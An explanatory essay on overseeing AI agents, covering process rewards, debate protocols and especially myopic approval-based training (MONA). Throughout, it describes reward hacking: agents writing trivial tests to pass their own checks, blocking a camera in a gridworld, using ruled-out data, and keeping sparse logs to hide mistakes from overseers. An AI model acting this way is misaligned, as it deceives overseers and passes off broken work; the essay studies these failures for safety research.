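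Sampling gives less protection once the system is in use. If one of the 200 actions is bad, a reviewer who checks ten at random has a 5% chance of seeing it. If ten are bad, the chance of seeing at least one is still only about 41%. A company could instead send the reviewer only the actions that are hard to undo, such as changing a customer's record. Reviewing eight of those would take eight minutes, but the other 192 actions would go ahead without anyone approving them at the time.

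Another way to save money is to train a model that scores steps, called a process reward model, to predict the overseer's judgements. Suppose people judge 100,000 actions for $100,000, and the model then scores all 6 million for a tenth of a cent each. The total is $106,000, less than 2% of the cost of having people judge everything.

The saving comes with errors that an agent can exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that process reward models can be biased, badly calibrated and open to reward hacking, whereas outcome rewards are hard to game when the checker is trustworthy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead lists process reward models as harder to hack than outcome rewards. Both can be right, depending on the checker. An agent that writes its own tests can easily earn an outcome reward without fixing anything, while an agent facing good hidden tests may find it easier to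 fool a learned judge. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) also reports that locating the first error in a solution, a basic part of a learned judge's job, remains difficult.

Ordinary code can check some steps exactly. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives checks from the type of data that each operation should accept and return. For example, a step that should produce a list of invoices fails if it produces anything else. These checks need no human labels, but they can't show whether listing the invoices was sensible.

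### Debate as a way to save human time

In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person decides who is right. If one debater can find the mistake in the other's work, the person only has to look at that mistake. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) interprets debate as a form of feedback on process, because the debaters argue over whether a person would endorse the reasoning behind a result.

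In their debate protocol, one debater, Alice, writes out every step of a task, the other, Bob, names a step that he thinks is wrong, and the verifier checks only that one. Suppose the task takes *T* steps, and some steps put a question of length *l* to a human judge who always gives the same answer to the same question. They also proved that the protocol then needs only O(1) human judgements, meaning a fixed number however large *T* is. Each honest debater's work grows as *T* log *T*, only slightly faster than the task itself, and verification time grows as *l* log *T*. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

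On the billing repair, Alice's run might cost $2, Bob's check another $2, and one minute of human time $1, for a total of $5 instead of $202. Over 30,000 training attempts, the human time falls from 100,000 hours to 500. The finished system would use no human time, because the proposal is to trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

The theorem applies only if Alice can write a record that a person could check given enough time. It also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. Real judges disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a further result for judgements that vary at random. The protocol then needs O(*K*²) judgements, where *K* measures how far a small change in the judges' answers can shift the final result. In the worst case, *K* grows in proportion to *T*, and the protocol does not reduce the number of judgements.

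Even a fixed number of judgements can be enormous. The published protocol for varying judgements settles a disputed step by taking 192*d*² log 100 samples, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. With *K* = 1 and a natural logarithm, that is about 20 million judgements for one step. Practical versions might need far fewer, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The theorem describes how the work grows with the length of the task, but gives little indication of how much work a debate would take.

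*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge has to inspect. If a circuit of simple logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs at most log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate, and the other, Bob, points to one that he says is wrong. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means, then three more for its two inputs and its output. This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which real systems don't have.

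When the debaters' abilities are limited, Alice may be able to hide a mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, in which she divides a question into parts and answers exactly one of them wrongly, but neither debater can feasibly work out which. The paper's protocol avoids this for problems whose answers are not too sensitive to any one part, but it guarantees the right result only on average over many questions.

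Li and colleagues extended the guarantee to each question. In their example, a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of exposing a lie. If Alice had claimed only 50 papers, one false paper could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check them all. The protocol therefore lets Bob win outright by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

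Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 when Alice claims two-thirds of the papers. If the parts are divided over *d* levels, each try gives Bob a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d* of finding a lie. With three levels and 99 parts at each division, that is at least one chance in 64, although the tree has 970,299 parts at the bottom. About 293 tries give Bob a 99% chance of finding a lie. He can make these tries using his own predictions of human judgements, then show a person the flaw he has found.

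They also proved that the number of queries must grow at least as fast as ρ^*d* in any protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Some work therefore still needs many queries. If any one of 200 steps can ruin a repair, ρ is 200 and random picking is no better than checking everything. Bob can check 200 steps himself, but if each step depends on 200 more, and each of those on another 200, he would have to check 8 million.

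### Experiments on process and outcome rewards

The early experiments used mathematics, where checking a final answer is easy. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues used school word problems. They counted wrong final answers separately from right answers reached through at least one wrong step, because checking only the answer would miss the faulty reasoning. According to the summary in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), outcome-only training needed few labels but often produced unreliable reasoning, and supervising the steps substantially reduced reasoning errors.

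In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues compared step supervision with outcome supervision for training reward models, which score solutions written by another model. They sampled between one and 200 solutions per problem and trained reward models on the same solutions with different labels. A large process reward model, rather than people, labeled the steps. Step supervision gave clearly better results than either kind of outcome supervision at every amount of data tested.

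OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* concluded that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also worked better, "at least in the math domain". A reader of its LessWrong post objected that the experiments showed better performance but connected this to safety only by analogy. The comparison also gave both methods the same number of solutions rather than the same budget. A program can check a final answer almost for free, so the money for one set of step labels might have bought many more solutions with outcome labels.

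Palandye and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on school word problems, using both kinds of reward. The model got 63.7% of final answers right with process rewards alone and 53.8% with outcome rewards alone. Mixing them did not always help. The model got 49.3% right when the reward was 10% process and 90% outcome.

The process-trained model gave better answers than the outcome-trained model, but its reasoning was worse. In a sample of 45 questions, 22% of its solutions were logically sound, compared with 40% of the outcome-trained model's, although according to the paper's summary, process rewards produced more valid steps. The process-trained model also wrote long solutions and sometimes repeated steps. Its reward was the share of steps that matched a published solution, so it could score well without a coherent argument. Most real work has no published solution to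 compare with, so a developer would have to pay for the labels that were free in this experiment.

### Step labels computed from outcomes

A developer can avoid paying human judges by estimating a step's value from what happens afterwards. Liu, Wang and colleagues pause a solution partway, let the model finish it several times, and count how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step is worth 0.75. The extra continuations take computing time, and earlier methods of this kind needed two rounds of sampling for every update. Liu, Wang and colleagues choose more selectively where to branch, and their larger model averaged 68.7 on six mathematics tests, compared with 66.3 for GRPO with outcome rewards alone.

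Running repeated continuations from the same step is much harder for agents that act in the world. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes that developers can't return a robot to an earlier state at will. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, make the same point about software agents that send emails or delete files. They also consider human labels for each step too expensive at scale for long agent tasks.

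Their alternative takes step scores from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. If training tripled the probability of an action, from 10% to 30%, the score is proportional to log 3. They proved that, for an ideally trained model, this score measures how much better an action is than the average one in the same situation. In experiments on several kinds of agent task, it worked better than reward models trained to score steps. But the score favours whatever training encouraged, including weak tests if outcome rewards taught the agent to write them.

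In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) instead trained a judge that reads a solution, reasons about it, labels each step and predicts whether the whole solution is correct. They rewarded only the final prediction, hoping that checking the steps properly would improve it. Training on 3,200 solutions labelled right or wrong raised a small model's score for finding errors in mathematics from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. The model outscored every other trained process reward model in the comparison, including one trained on human step labels that scored 56.5, though the models also differed in other ways.

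The same training helped much less with agents. The judge's accuracy at identifying the first bad action rose from 43.7% to 49.1%, so it was still wrong about half the time. Fan and colleagues offer an explanation from information theory. The information about the steps in the judge's reasoning is at least

H(*D* | *R*) − H_b(*P*) − H(*D* | *Y*, *R*).

Here *D* is the true outcome, *R* is the information the judge has before reasoning, *P* is the judge's error rate and *Y* is the true set of step labels. H measures uncertainty in bits, and H_b is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event. Suppose success and failure are equally likely before the judge reasons, and the judge is wrong 10% of the time. The first two terms then give 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. In mathematics, good steps almost always lead to a good answer, so the last term might be only 0.1, which leaves a guarantee of 0.43 bits. But an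 agent can act sensibly and still fail because a website is down. If that raises the last term to 0.6, the total falls below zero and there is no guarantee.

### Summed step rewards are not myopic

Dense step rewards can speed up learning, but *RSPO* (2026) warns that they may conflict with the outcome reward. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give an exact condition for avoiding this conflict. At every point in a run, every action that maximizes the expected total of step rewards must also maximize the expected outcome. A score based only on the latest search result could break this condition by ignoring evidence from earlier searches.

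A developer can meet the condition by rewarding changes in an estimate of progress. If the estimated chance of a repair goes from 20% to 35%, then to 30% and then to 60%, the step rewards are +15, −5 and +30. They add up to 40, the difference between the last estimate and the first. If the estimate returns to zero at the end of every run, the total doesn't depend on what the agent did, so the agent's best strategy is the same as without the step rewards. This also has a drawback for safety, because when cheating earns the highest measured outcome, it remains the best strategy after the step rewards are added.

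This condition concerns rewards summed over the rest of a run, whereas myopic training counts only the immediate reward. The difference matters even when people assign every reward. Suppose an agent can keep a detailed log of its work, which scores 7 out of 10, or a sparse one, which scores 4. With the detailed log, the overseer notices small mistakes in the next two actions and gives each a 5. With the sparse log, the overseer misses them and gives each an 8. The agent gets a total of 17 with the detailed log and 20 with the sparse one, so an agent trained on the sum learns to hide its mistakes. Under myopic training, only the 7 and the 4 count, so the agent learns to keep the detailed log.

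The experiments on process supervision are therefore weak evidence of how MONA-style training would affect performance. Lightman and colleagues trained models to score solutions, Palandye and colleagues gave each solution a single score based on its steps, and Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated the value of steps from final answers. A negative tax in these cases shows that detailed feedback can be useful, but not that an agent can do without learning from the consequences of its actions.

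### A judge trained on past outcomes

MONA's protection depends on overseers judging an action before they see where it leads. The cheapest step labels break this rule because they are averages of outcomes, as when a developer runs eight continuations from a step and counts the successes. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) explicitly adds a discounted reward for the final answer to each step's label. Using outcomes to label steps is especially tempting when training agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* explains that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so researchers estimate its value from eventual results.

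A judge trained on old runs and then left unchanged is harder to classify. It satisfies the rule about timing because it scores each new action before the action's result is known. Human experts also learn from past results, but they can usually explain why a step is good. The judge may have learned only that certain steps tend to come before high scores.

Suppose the developer has records of 1,000 repairs. The agent wrote weak tests in 100 of them, and 95% of those repairs passed, compared with 60% of the other 900. A judge trained on these records to predict success will give weak tests higher scores, and myopic training on those scores will teach the new agent to write them. The new agent can therefore learn cheats that are already in the records, even though myopic training prevents it from discovering new multi-step cheats by being rewarded for their results.

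Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, are more hopeful about imperfect judges. They argue that outcome rewards favour shortcuts, easy patterns that predict the right answer only in the training data. They also argue that checking each step removes shortcuts that can't produce valid steps. In their theory, this works even if the judge learned from outcomes, as long as the judge and the agent don't rely on the same shortcuts. They are most likely to share shortcuts when the judge learned from the same agent's runs.

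How often the developer retrains the judge also matters. If the judge learns from the agent's latest results after every batch, it will start to approve cheats that have succeeded. Actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method, works in this way. One model learns to predict future reward, and another learns to choose actions that the first rates highly. Such a system would not be approval-bounded even if the developer called the first model an overseer.

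A developer could keep some of the saving by having people inspect the old runs before the judge learns from them. Inspecting 5,000 runs at 30 minutes each would take 2,500 hours and cost $150,000. The judge would learn from the runs that people considered honest successes, and the developer would update it with new results only after people had inspected those too. This costs more than the $106,000 judge trained on human step labels, but it uses evidence about what worked. The method would still pass on any cheat the inspectors missed.

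## Performance lost when an overseer must see why an action is good

Even if approval cost nothing to collect, a system trained on it might perform worse than one trained on outcomes, because approval training doesn't reward good actions whose value the overseer can't see in advance. The size of the loss depends on how often such actions come up, and on how many of the outcome-trained agent's inexplicable successes would really have been reward hacking.

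### From ordinary reinforcement learning to MONA

As before, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards for the present action and the ones after it, and γ is the discount on later rewards. For a task whose last step is T, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1) r_T.

MONA replaces every reward after the first with A₁, the overseer's estimate of how much the present action improves the agent's prospects, so the agent maximises

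r₁ + A₁.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe an M-step version, which counts the rewards of M steps and relies on the overseer after that:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(M−1) r_M + A_M.

Setting M to 1 gives MONA. When M covers the whole task, the overseer has nothing left to forecast and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. The method needs little new machinery. The developer collects complete attempts as usual, splits each one into single steps, adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward and runs a standard training update on the steps.

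On a 200-action repair with M set to 10, a search at action 40 gets credit for the rewards of actions 40 to 49, and the overseer only has to judge the agent's position after action 49. That forecast is easier, but the agent can now learn any cheat that is rewarded within ten steps. Later rewards also have some indirect influence, because they shape the agent's behavior at action 49, which affects the reward credited to the search at action 40. A longer window doesn't always raise the total reward. In one small example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91 because the worse route looks better over two steps.

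To see how MONA can lose performance, suppose that comparing the clocks on two servers is one way to find the double charge. The overseer has never known a clock to cause a double charge, so they give this action a 20% chance of leading to a repair, and they give a log search 60%. The log search does work 60% of the time, but the clock comparison works 80% of the time. An outcome-trained agent discovers this by trying both, whereas the MONA agent learns to search the logs and repairs 20 fewer faults in every 100. If the overseer had guessed 65% for the clock comparison, the guess would still have been 15 points too low, but the MONA agent would have lost nothing, because its choice depends only on which action the overseer rates higher.

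Small errors can still add up over a long task. If r₁ + A₁ is never further than *e* from the action's true value, each action the agent chooses is at most 2*e* worse than the best one available, so the loss over T actions is at most 2*e*T. In the worst case, where every error leads the agent to a worse action and it has no chance to recover, errors of a tenth of a percentage point could lower the success rate on a 200-action repair by 40 points.

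Many errors are easy to recover from. In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' post about MONA, Shah, who helped develop the method, imagined an agent booking a table at a restaurant. An inattentive overseer approves a click on "Menu". The overseer can see what has happened so far, so they next approve going back and then clicking "Book". The agent wastes two actions but still gets the table. Shah expected this kind of agent to be somewhat inefficient rather than useless, but he took no position on how it would compare with an agent trained on outcomes.

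An agent trained with MONA can also outperform the person whose judgement it relies on. Suppose an expert rates each action by the reward they could expect if they took over right after it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained on these ratings earns at least as much reward as the expert, provided the ratings are accurate and the training works perfectly. The agent can always pick the action the expert would have taken, and sometimes the expert recognises a better one. For example, the expert's usual next move might lead to a repair 60% of the time, while they can see that another move would raise this to 70%. An agent that only imitated the expert would stay at 60%, but one trained on the ratings takes the better move and gets a similar opportunity at every later step.

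MONA also provably finds the best possible behaviour if the overseer's forecasts match the future reward the best possible agent would get. The method therefore doesn't itself limit performance, but an overseer who could make those forecasts would already know how to do the task perfectly.

### Move 37

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the total measured reward. If training works perfectly, an agent trained on anything else can at best match that total. This is why Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA will earn less reward "almost by definition".

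Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first mistook its 37th move in the second game for a blunder, and people understood how good it was only after the game. They think this move would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because no human overseer could have predicted how much it would help.

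Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubts this is a good example. When he discussed MONA with David Lindner, another of its authors, he recalled that Lee returned to the board and thought hard about the move instead of dismissing it. The commentators found it unusual but seemed to understand the idea once they saw it. Filan guessed that a strong amateur would have rated the move poorly, but a top professional might have rated it well. He thought some of the openings AI systems have discovered were better examples, because human players could not see why a single move was good until they had played out about ten more. A typical game lasts about 200 moves, so an overseer who could look ten moves ahead might recover much of the performance MONA would otherwise lose.

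Lindner replied that a team of experts could debate a strange move before rating it, but he still expected some exceptionally good moves to remain out of reach. Filan proposed measuring the loss directly by training a Go program with MONA, with a strong amateur's judgement as the approval, and seeing how much better than the amateur the program becomes.

Go is unusual because its reward is exact. A program either wins or loses, so a strategy that keeps winning must be good, even if no one understands it. An opaque strategy that passes a billing program's tests may be a discovery, or it may exploit something the tests don't cover. Suppose that such a strategy saves the company $5 if it works and costs $50 if it only appears to. Allowing opaque strategies then saves money on average only if fewer than one in 11 are harmful. An overseer who can't tell which strategies are harmful will also find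 it hard to estimate that fraction, and past experience will help less as the agent gets better at finding strategies.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend MONA for today's agents. When they wrote the paper, they thought agents could do only limited harm, and they expected developers to detect and patch most reward hacking. They intend the method for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

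### Two-step tasks and a gridworld

In the test-writing experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a short programming problem, wrote ten tests for it in its first turn and wrote the program in its second. Another Flash model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to consider whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program also reinforced the tests that came before it.

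With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, and then a program that always returned that answer. As a result, on average over ten runs of each method, it scored higher than the MONA model on the training reward but lower on the better tests that the developers had held out of training.

The weights the developers chose help explain this. Test quality counted for only a tenth as much as the program, so lowering the tests' grade by half a point reduced the ordinary model's reward by 0.05, while passing one more test out of ten raised it by 0.1. MONA avoids this trade-off because it trains the first turn on the tests' grade alone.

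Easy tests can still be correct, however, so Filan asked why the MONA model didn't write them. Lindner thought the main reason was that the grader gave slightly higher scores to thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He considered this realistic, since a person would also find it strange if every test had the same answer. But the developers did not run the experiment with a grader that ignored thoroughness. MONA's advantage may therefore depend on the overseer at least slightly preferring the better action, even if they can't say what is wrong with the worse one.

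The experiment is also an odd way to measure how much a model can learn from approval. Flash was already so good at these problems that training would hardly have improved it, so the developers told it to act as a bad programmer and write an incorrect solution. Some of the later improvement may have come from recovering skills that this instruction had suppressed. Farquhar and colleagues say the instruction probably affected learning in subtle ways.

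In the other language-model task, reviewing loan applications, the agent given ordinary training scored higher by using information the developers had ruled out, while the agent trained with MONA came close to the best score possible without that information.

Both of these tasks had only two steps, so the overseer never had to judge an action by what it might lead to 50 steps later, and errors in approval could not build up. Farquhar and colleagues first tried more realistic settings, but one of them explained below their post that they had found it hard to make even ordinary reinforcement learning work with language models over many steps. He expected this to have become easier, but the core team had moved on to other work. There still seems to be no published test of MONA on long tasks with current models.

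The longer tasks took place in Camera Dropbox, a toy world of 16 squares. The agent earns one point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The developers want it to push in only one box, and a camera ends the attempt when it detects a box falling. But an agent that first blocks the camera's view with a box can push in two. If the honest route takes eight steps and the cheat takes 20, the measured rewards are about 0.92 and 1.80. Under the scoring the developers want, which subtracts a point for the second box instead of adding one, the cheat scores about −0.20.

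An agent trained without approval and with a short horizon failed at the task, because the reward for the first box was too far ahead to affect its early moves. With a longer horizon it learned to push in one box, and with a longer one still it learned to hack the reward by blocking the camera. With accurate approval, an agent with a horizon of one step pushed in a single box as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but even with a lot of noise they found a horizon that gave strong performance without reward hacking.

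When the cheat required more boxes to block the camera, the agent could use a longer horizon without cheating. A developer who knew how many steps the shortest serious cheat would take could set the horizon just below that number and keep as much performance as possible. In real work nobody knows this number, so the developer would have to guess low and accept a larger loss of performance.

The overseer in the gridworld had an unrealistic advantage. Farquhar and colleagues worked out the best policy under the intended scoring, then used that policy's value at each position as the approval. They simulated a worse overseer by adding random errors. A person's errors are more likely to follow a pattern, like those of the overseer who never thinks of clocks. An overseer with a blind spot will mark down an unfamiliar good action every time, whereas random errors will sometimes favour it.

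### Replacing the ideal overseer with a learned one

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the gridworld result and then tried a more realistic source of approval. In the original team's released data, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of attempts and did what the developers wanted in 7.7%. The MONA agent cheated in 0.0% and did what the developers wanted in 99.9%. These percentages come from the original training runs, so they confirm the published contrast but are not an independent replication.

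Heath then replaced the ideal overseer with two simple models, one trained to predict intended behaviour and the other to predict cheating. The approval for an action was the first prediction minus the second. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did what the developers wanted in only 11.9% of attempts.

This is weak evidence that learned approval reduces performance. The best agent had only 1,536 steps of practice (about 31 attempts, if each lasted the full 50 steps), compared with about a million steps in the original experiment. Most configurations were run only once, and the work has not been peer reviewed. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything also has little opportunity to cheat, so the result is weak evidence of safety as well. Longer training could have produced a capable agent that cheats or one that doesn't.

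The learned overseer also relied on labelled examples of cheating. These are easy to produce in the gridworld, because a program can check whether a box is blocking the camera. MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise the cheat, so a developer could not label the examples needed to train the second model.

### How much the overseer may learn about outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe. Each later method generally lets the agent learn more kinds of useful action, but makes approval more like a reward for results.

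| What the approval is based on | What the agent can learn | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's own plan for finishing the task | Actions that would help the overseer finish it | The overseer rejects good plans that they could not carry out |
| The overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be to the agent | Plans that the overseer can recognise but could not have produced | The overseer approves an action that only looks useful |
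| A forecast by a stronger predictor, such as a research team or prediction market | Plans that the predictor can understand | The predictor foresees a high score but doesn't report that it comes from cheating |
| The result when the overseer finishes the task, in a simulation or in reality | Actions that help the overseer for reasons nobody foresaw | The agent sets up a cheat that the overseer completes without noticing |
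| The result when the agent finishes the task in a simulation | Nearly anything that works in the simulation | The agent learns cheats that work in the simulation |
| The result when the agent finishes the task in reality | Anything that ordinary reinforcement learning can find | MONA gives no protection |

An overseer who can't read a memory dump, a record of everything a program was holding in memory when it failed, would have no use for one in their own plan. They could still approve of collecting one if they knew the agent could read it. Judging actions by a forecast of what the agent can do, rather than by the overseer's own plan, therefore makes the agent much more capable with what seems a small increase in risk. Farquhar and colleagues expect such forecasts to be the right choice in many cases, and they say the approval in their language-model experiments is based on them.

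A prediction market could rate actions that no single person understands well. But traders profit from predicting the score correctly, however it comes about. If some of them notice that the agent is quietly turning off customers' error reports, they will bet that complaints will fall. The overseer sees a confident forecast and approves the action, whereas an overseer without the forecast might have rejected it because it made no sense.

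The experiments showed that reward hacking can return quickly when approval depends on results. In the loan task, the developers had a frozen model finish each attempt and used the outcome as the approval for the agent's first step. Training still counted only one step at a time, but the agent learned to hack the reward by influencing the frozen model's decision.

Filan made the more general point that a moderately good forecaster can be more dangerous than a poor one. The dangerous overseer is one who can predict that the agent will get a high score but not how. An overseer who can't foresee the high score has no reason to reward the cheat, and one who sees how the agent would get it will reject the cheat. An overseer could be able to predict only the score when the agent delegates. If the agent proposes to start a program that will keep changing the billing code until complaints stop, the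 overseer can reasonably expect complaints to stop, but may not realise that the program could do this by breaking the complaint form. Lindner thought a person would rarely be in this position, but agreed that a prediction market might be.

A developer can recover some performance without going far down the list. In a comment on Farquhar and colleagues' post, Shah recommended letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action before rating it. In the billing repair, the overseer would see what a log search returned before rating the search, but would rate the patch without waiting to see whether it worked. Shah considered this mostly safe and expected it to prevent many simple mistakes.

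The agent can also explain its action before the overseer rates it. A reader of the post suggested that raters should then reward understandability as well as progress, so that a leap they can't follow scores lower than a series of steps they can, even if the leap is correct. The agent would then keep some of the ability it would otherwise lose, but it would have to do more work. If it could go straight from a log entry to the faulty line, but the overseer needs eight steps to follow the reasoning, the repair takes seven more steps than necessary. That is a lot of extra work, but much better than no repair. Asking for explanations also makes the system less safe, because the agent can learn to persuade the overseer, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that it makes reward hacking within a single step more likely.

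The size of each step matters for the same reason. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but small enough that no single step could do unacceptable harm. For a weak agent, one step might be a whole patch. They think the limit could be strict for a system much more capable than people, and that nobody yet knows where it would be.

### Knowledge that the overseer can't reach

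Explanations don't help if the agent can't put what it knows into words, or if nobody can check whether the words are true. Christiano calls this kind of knowledge inaccessible information. A model trained to predict what Alice will say may have learned a lot about what she is thinking, because knowing her thoughts improves its predictions. The developer can compare its predictions with what Alice says, but has no similar way to check an answer about her thoughts. Christiano worries that an AI system free to pursue results could act on such knowledge, while a system that needs approval could use only what its overseer can get out of it and confirm.

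On the billing repair, a model trained on millions of past faults might have learned that a certain style of code often contains hidden errors. An outcome-trained agent can look there first, while an approval-trained agent has to convince an overseer who hasn't learned the pattern. The true reason ("files like this are often wrong") may sound no more convincing than a made-up one.

The gap could be much wider in advanced research. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, imagines an AI system that is designing futuristic nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The overseer doesn't know what this phrase means, so they can't tell whether the plan is good. A reader replied that the system must have built the new concept out of older ones, so a developer could reward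 it for explanations that the overseer can follow. This might work for a concept that takes an hour to explain, but it is much less practical if the overseer would need years of study first.

Arbital's *Approval directed agents* is more optimistic. It describes an overseer, Hugh, who rates the decisions of an AI system called Arthur. If Hugh can think in depth about each of Arthur's many small decisions, Arthur can become much smarter than he is. Hugh could also use powerful computers, assistants and a great deal of time, and Arthur could help him become a better overseer. According to the article, approval should capture the benefits of pursuing a goal directly in most situations. But Hugh's deliberation is hypothetical, and the article leaves open how much of it a developer could provide in practice. Some of the help would also have to come from dividing hard questions into smaller ones.

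The main reason for hope is that people generally find it easier to judge an answer than to produce one, as Hubinger points out. Lindner told Filan that he finds it much easier to evaluate a research proposal than to think of one. He often tells students that an idea is excellent when he would never have had it himself. An agent trained on his approval might therefore become a better researcher than he is, and one trained on the approval of better researchers might go further. Lindner thinks MONA could go well beyond human ability, far enough to automate alignment research, though he does not claim it could match the best system that outcome training might produce with a well-specified reward.

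This advantage varies a lot between tasks. A reader of Farquhar and colleagues' post distinguished tasks where a good idea is obvious once proposed, tasks where judging an idea is hard but still easier than having it, and tasks where judging is harder. A short proof is usually in the first group. A design for a large program is harder to judge, but a reviewer can still notice problems they would not have known how to avoid. It is easy to propose a plausible ten-year plan for a company but very hard to know whether it will work. Training on approval adds little there, because the overseer has to do most of the thinking the agent was supposed to do.

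The MONA experiments slightly support the claim that an agent can outperform its overseer. A reader asked whether the developers would have done just as well by letting the overseer model choose the actions. One author replied that MONA had raised real performance during training in both language-model tasks. In the loan task, the overseer and the agent began as the same model, so the agent ended up better at the task than the overseer would have been. However, part of the feedback in each task came from outside the overseer, such as whether the program passed its tests. In the test-writing task, the overseer also had an advantage, because only the agent was instructed to program badly.

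### Ngo's case against myopic training

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued in *Arguments Against Myopic Training* that rewarding one action at a time may protect less than it seems to. Filan put Ngo's argument to Lindner. An overseer who rates an action by imagining its consequences can be fooled by the imagined future as easily as by a real one. In Ngo's example, an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines the rest of the book and approves the paragraph, either because they don't recognise the book as propaganda for AI or because they can tell it will sell. The system can best earn this approval by planning the whole book around what the overseer will enjoy imagining, even though each paragraph is rewarded only for its own rating.

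The theorem about perfect forecasts shows that if the overseer predicts the measured reward perfectly, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning favour the same behaviour, including the same cheats. Better forecasts therefore reduce the loss of performance, but they also remove the difference between the two methods. MONA is safer only because the overseer leaves some of the reward out of the forecast or refuses to approve some actions.

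Lindner accepted that a long-term cheat could in principle earn the highest approval, but he doubted that training would find it. Training changes a model gradually, so each small move towards the cheat would have to look better to the overseer than ordinary work. Filan answered with a deliberately far-fetched story in which an AI system that makes chemicals happens to produce one that makes people slightly woozy and cheerful. The overseer foresees being pleased with it later and so approves it now, and training pushes the system towards stronger versions. Lindner said he had no argument against this story, and that the question was how often something that looks good locally would also set up a later cheat.

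In their post on MONA, Shah, Farquhar and Lindner give a reply that depends less on which behaviors training happens to produce. Rewarding an agent for distant outcomes encourages it to seek things that help with almost any goal, such as resources or control over how people measure its success. They consider this an especially dangerous kind of reward hacking. When an agent instead finds a way to get high approval for one step, the most likely result is a useless action.

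If this is right, MONA turns some of the harm from reward hacking into alignment tax. The developer can see in the results when a useless action wastes time and money, but a successful long-term cheat looks like good performance, so the measured scores would again overstate the tax.

Another of Ngo's concerns is that an agent may reason about its goals while it works and choose an action that commits its future selves to a plan, even though training never rewarded this. The paper says this won't necessarily happen, but accepts that myopic training can't rule it out.

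### Approval without amplification

Most proposals for making an overseer wise enough to judge a very capable agent rely on amplification. Byrnes rejects amplification because he thinks it would never produce an AI system powerful enough to matter much, but he wants to keep the idea of an agent guided by approval. He builds on a distinction by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. An agent that tries to maximise a person's future approval has a reason to deceive or brainwash them, but one that evaluates plans by the person's present judgement will score a brainwashing plan badly, because the person would hate to be brainwashed.

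Byrnes thinks human pride works in this second way. In his example, Alex greatly admires an honest man called Hugh and wants his approval. Tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest might impress the real Hugh later, but the Hugh in Alex's imagination is appalled by the trick now, so the plan feels bad and Alex usually drops it. Since people can be both highly intelligent and guided by this kind of approval, Byrnes concludes that the two are compatible in practice.

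An AI system that worked like this would need billions or trillions of judgements about its own plans, far more than people could supply. It would have to learn an imitation of its overseer and consult that instead. Byrnes identifies two problems with this and says he doesn't know whether either has a solution. The imitation may give different judgements from the real overseer, and it can't evaluate ideas the overseer doesn't understand, such as the plan about plasma resonances.

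His replies to readers do suggest one way to reduce the loss of performance. He points out that a physicist may take pride in living up to the example of Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom could judge an idea in string theory. The imagined figure influences how the physicist behaves, but the physicist's technical judgement comes from elsewhere. An AI system might likewise use approval to decide whether a plan is honest, and skills learned from results to decide whether it will work. The overseer would only have to judge whether the system was being open about the nanotechnology, without having to understand it.

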